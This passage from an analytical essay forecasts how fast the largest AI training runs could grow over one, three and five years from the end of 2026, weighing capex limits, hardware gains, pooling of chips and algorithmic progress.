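| Algorithms improve about 1.4-fold a year after waking | About threefold a year, by one recent estimate |
| Room to raise the run share falls to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030 | About 40-fold at the end of 2025 |
| Chip supply, not willingness to pay, limits total computing | Memory makers have sold most of their output years ahead |

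The first row compares two different things, what AI could do and what customers pay for it. If companies have been slow to adopt AI, it might already be able to do more than 6 percent of cognitive tasks. But investors didn't wait for clear proof of that. They raised their budgets gradually over several years as products improved and customers arrived.

The comparison of spending growth also makes Davidson's forecast look worse than it was. He estimated how fast factories could increase chip production and left out price increases, which capex includes. Some of the recent growth came from companies moving money out of other projects. His estimate of how much the run share could grow covered all the world's graphics chips, including those in gaming computers, so the 40-fold figure isn't strictly comparable.

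Much of the acceleration in spending that Davidson expected once the world woke up to AI has already happened. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, close to Davidson's lower figure for growth after that wake-up. Any further surge would start from that pace.

### When spending can no longer outgrow income

Spending growth could instead slow. The five largest hyperscalers' capex has been growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent. The companies can cover the difference with debt and new shares only for a while. If capex keeps growing at that pace from close to $800 billion in 2026, it will reach $2.1 trillion in 2028. That is a generous estimate of what the companies could spend from cash and borrowing in one year. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as their cash flow, perhaps after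 falling first.

If spending grew 23 percent a year and each dollar bought 1.39 times as much computing as the year before, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold.

The forum analysis behind the 3.55-fold figure reaches a similar date by projecting the price of a single training system. At its recent growth rate, that price would rise from $22–28 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. In this analysis, the 2028 system is barely affordable and the 2030 system is out of reach unless AI becomes far more useful by then. With no further growth in spending, computing power would increase only 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

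The largest sites are already behind this schedule. A $140 billion system in 2028 would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at the start of that year. But the forecast for the following decades is probably too pessimistic, because successful AI companies would still get richer. After readers raised this objection, the forum analyst moved the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045, which implies growth of about 1.55-fold a year.

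Even 1.4-fold growth isn't guaranteed. Chip companies fund research from their sales, so if sales stopped growing, research budgets might too, and chips would improve more slowly. Lower profit margins could offset this for a time. If competition removed chip designers' entire margin, perhaps 60 percent of a system's cost, each dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computing. That equals almost three years of ordinary improvement, but it could happen only once.

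The shortage of training text could also get worse because many recent models use only part of their parameters for each token, which saves computing but requires more text. For one such design, the forum analysis estimates that a run on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Even a developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to repeat them 14 times. In published experiments, repeating text about five times does little harm, but further repetition helps less.

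The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether models still improve predictably with more compute, how fast developers are adding compute, and how useful each tenfold increase is in practice. Models could keep improving predictably while the improvements became too small to justify their price, and developers would then stop adding compute before they ran out of money.

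Another reason to expect slower progress is that reinforcement learning was cheap to expand only while it was a small part of training budgets. A developer that spends 1 percent of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold and pay only 9 percent more in total. Once the share reaches half, the same increase makes the total budget 5.5 times as large.

Research on time horizons gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown in compute growth would matter. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued that time horizons should grow at a rate proportional to compute growth, because developers also need compute to find better algorithms. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they estimated that AI would handle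 month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued. Under this assumption, time horizons that double every six months when compute grows 3.55-fold a year would double every 14 months if compute grew 1.7-fold a year.

Their result depends on algorithms and compute slowing together. Both have grown steadily in recent years, so past data can't easily separate their effects.

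### What could make up the difference

Improving algorithms costs less than building larger data centres, so algorithms could keep improving after spending slowed. The table shows two ways their progress might respond to the slowdown, assuming they now improve threefold a year.

| | Growth in compute | Improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 3.55-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold |
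| Spending slows, algorithms don't | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |

Keeping the recent pace of 10.7-fold a year would require algorithms to improve about 6.2-fold a year. Because improvements multiply, research would have to go about 1.7 times as fast as now to achieve that. Davidson thinks AI that did 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.8 times. The people freed from those tasks could work on the other 60 percent, which alone would make research 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6), and AI could do its own share faster than they did. He expects automating only 20 percent of the tasks to speed research up 1.3 times, which would not be enough.

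A stronger version of this reply is that AI could speed up its own research. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. The estimate from image-recognition research is about 2.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. Davidson halves this to 1.25 because he expects general AI to be harder to improve, and his simulations allow anything from 0.8 to 5. He gives about a 65 percent chance that progress would accelerate for a time without more chips.

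That figure applies to AI that can already do all of a researcher's cognitive work. Partly automated research gives a smaller boost, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Researchers also need chips for experiments, however quickly they think of ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model leaves out this kind of runaway progress, so it can't rule it out.

New revenue, by contrast, would let spending keep growing. To increase capex by 70 percent a year without relying more on debt, the hyperscalers would need their cash flow to grow by 70 percent too. That means an extra $490 billion in the first year, 4.5 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter rate.

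The forum analysis suggests two benchmarks for how far revenue could grow. A product that is mildly useful to nearly everyone earns a company around $100 billion a year, judging by today's technology giants. AI that can replace workers would compete for part of the tens of trillions of dollars the world pays in wages. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. If it grows past a few hundred billion dollars without slowing, the second benchmark will look more relevant, and the hyperscalers will find it easier to keep borrowing.

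### One, three and five years from the end of 2026

The size of the largest run depends on how much the world spends on AI computing, how much each dollar buys and how much of the result goes into one run:

growth of the largest run = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in run share

The low and high values below come from the evidence on each factor.

In the low case, spending rises 1.4-fold in 2027, close to Wachter and Wachter's forecast, and then stops growing. The high case starts with 2.1-fold growth, the fastest recent rate for a large group of AI companies. After three years, spending by the five largest hyperscalers reaches $3.1 trillion, their estimated limit if they also sold $1 trillion of shares. Spending then grows with their cash flow.

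The low case assumes that computing per dollar stays flat for the first year because of shortages, then grows 1.3-fold a year as chips improve. The high case assumes steady growth of 1.39-fold a year.

In the low case, the run's share of the world's chips stays the same. In the high case, one developer's run uses a tenth of the world's chips after a year, and a national project's run uses a fifth after three years and two-fifths after five.

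| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 3.9 times | 1.4 to 5.9 times |
| Computing per dollar | 1 to 1.4 times | 1.7 to 2.7 times | 2.9 to 5.2 times |
| Run share | 1 to 12 times | 1 to 22 times | 1 to 44 times |
| **Largest run, all values low** | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| **Largest run, high values but run share unchanged** | 2.9 times | 10 times | 31 times |
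| **Largest run, all values high** | 35 times | 230 times | 1,350 times |
| Recent trend of 3.55-fold a year | 3.6 times | 45 times | 560 times |

If someone decides to pool chips, run share is the largest factor at every horizon, accounting for about 70 percent of the orders of magnitude gained in the first year of the high case and a little over half after five years. If nobody pools chips, spending is the largest factor in the high case, though computing per dollar contributes almost as much by the fifth year. In the low case, spending provides all the growth in the first year, but better hardware provides most of it by the third.

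A surge's lead over the recent trend also shrinks over time. If all values are high, the largest run is ten times as large as the trend implies after one year, five times after three and 2.4 times after five. If the run share stays the same, the largest run falls below the trend even with the high values for spending and hardware.

The high values are unlikely to all occur together. A surge in spending would raise chip prices, so each dollar would buy less, and chips spread over many sites would do less useful work. A training run that used 0.9 percent of the 41 million H100-equivalents now running for 100 days would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Multiplying that by 230 gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, one and a half times what Epoch AI thought power and chip supplies would probably allow by 2030. The calculation also tracks each year's purchases, not the stock of working chips, which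 would lag behind a surge and keep growing for a while after spending levelled off.

Algorithms could matter as much as money over the same period. If they improve threefold a year, they would multiply effective compute by 27 in three years. In the high case, effective compute would then grow about 6,000-fold, which is most of the 10,000-fold increase that Davidson thinks separates AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them. With high spending but an unchanged run share, it would grow about 280-fold. In the low case, it would grow about 65-fold if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but only about tenfold if their improvement slowed to 1.6-fold a year.
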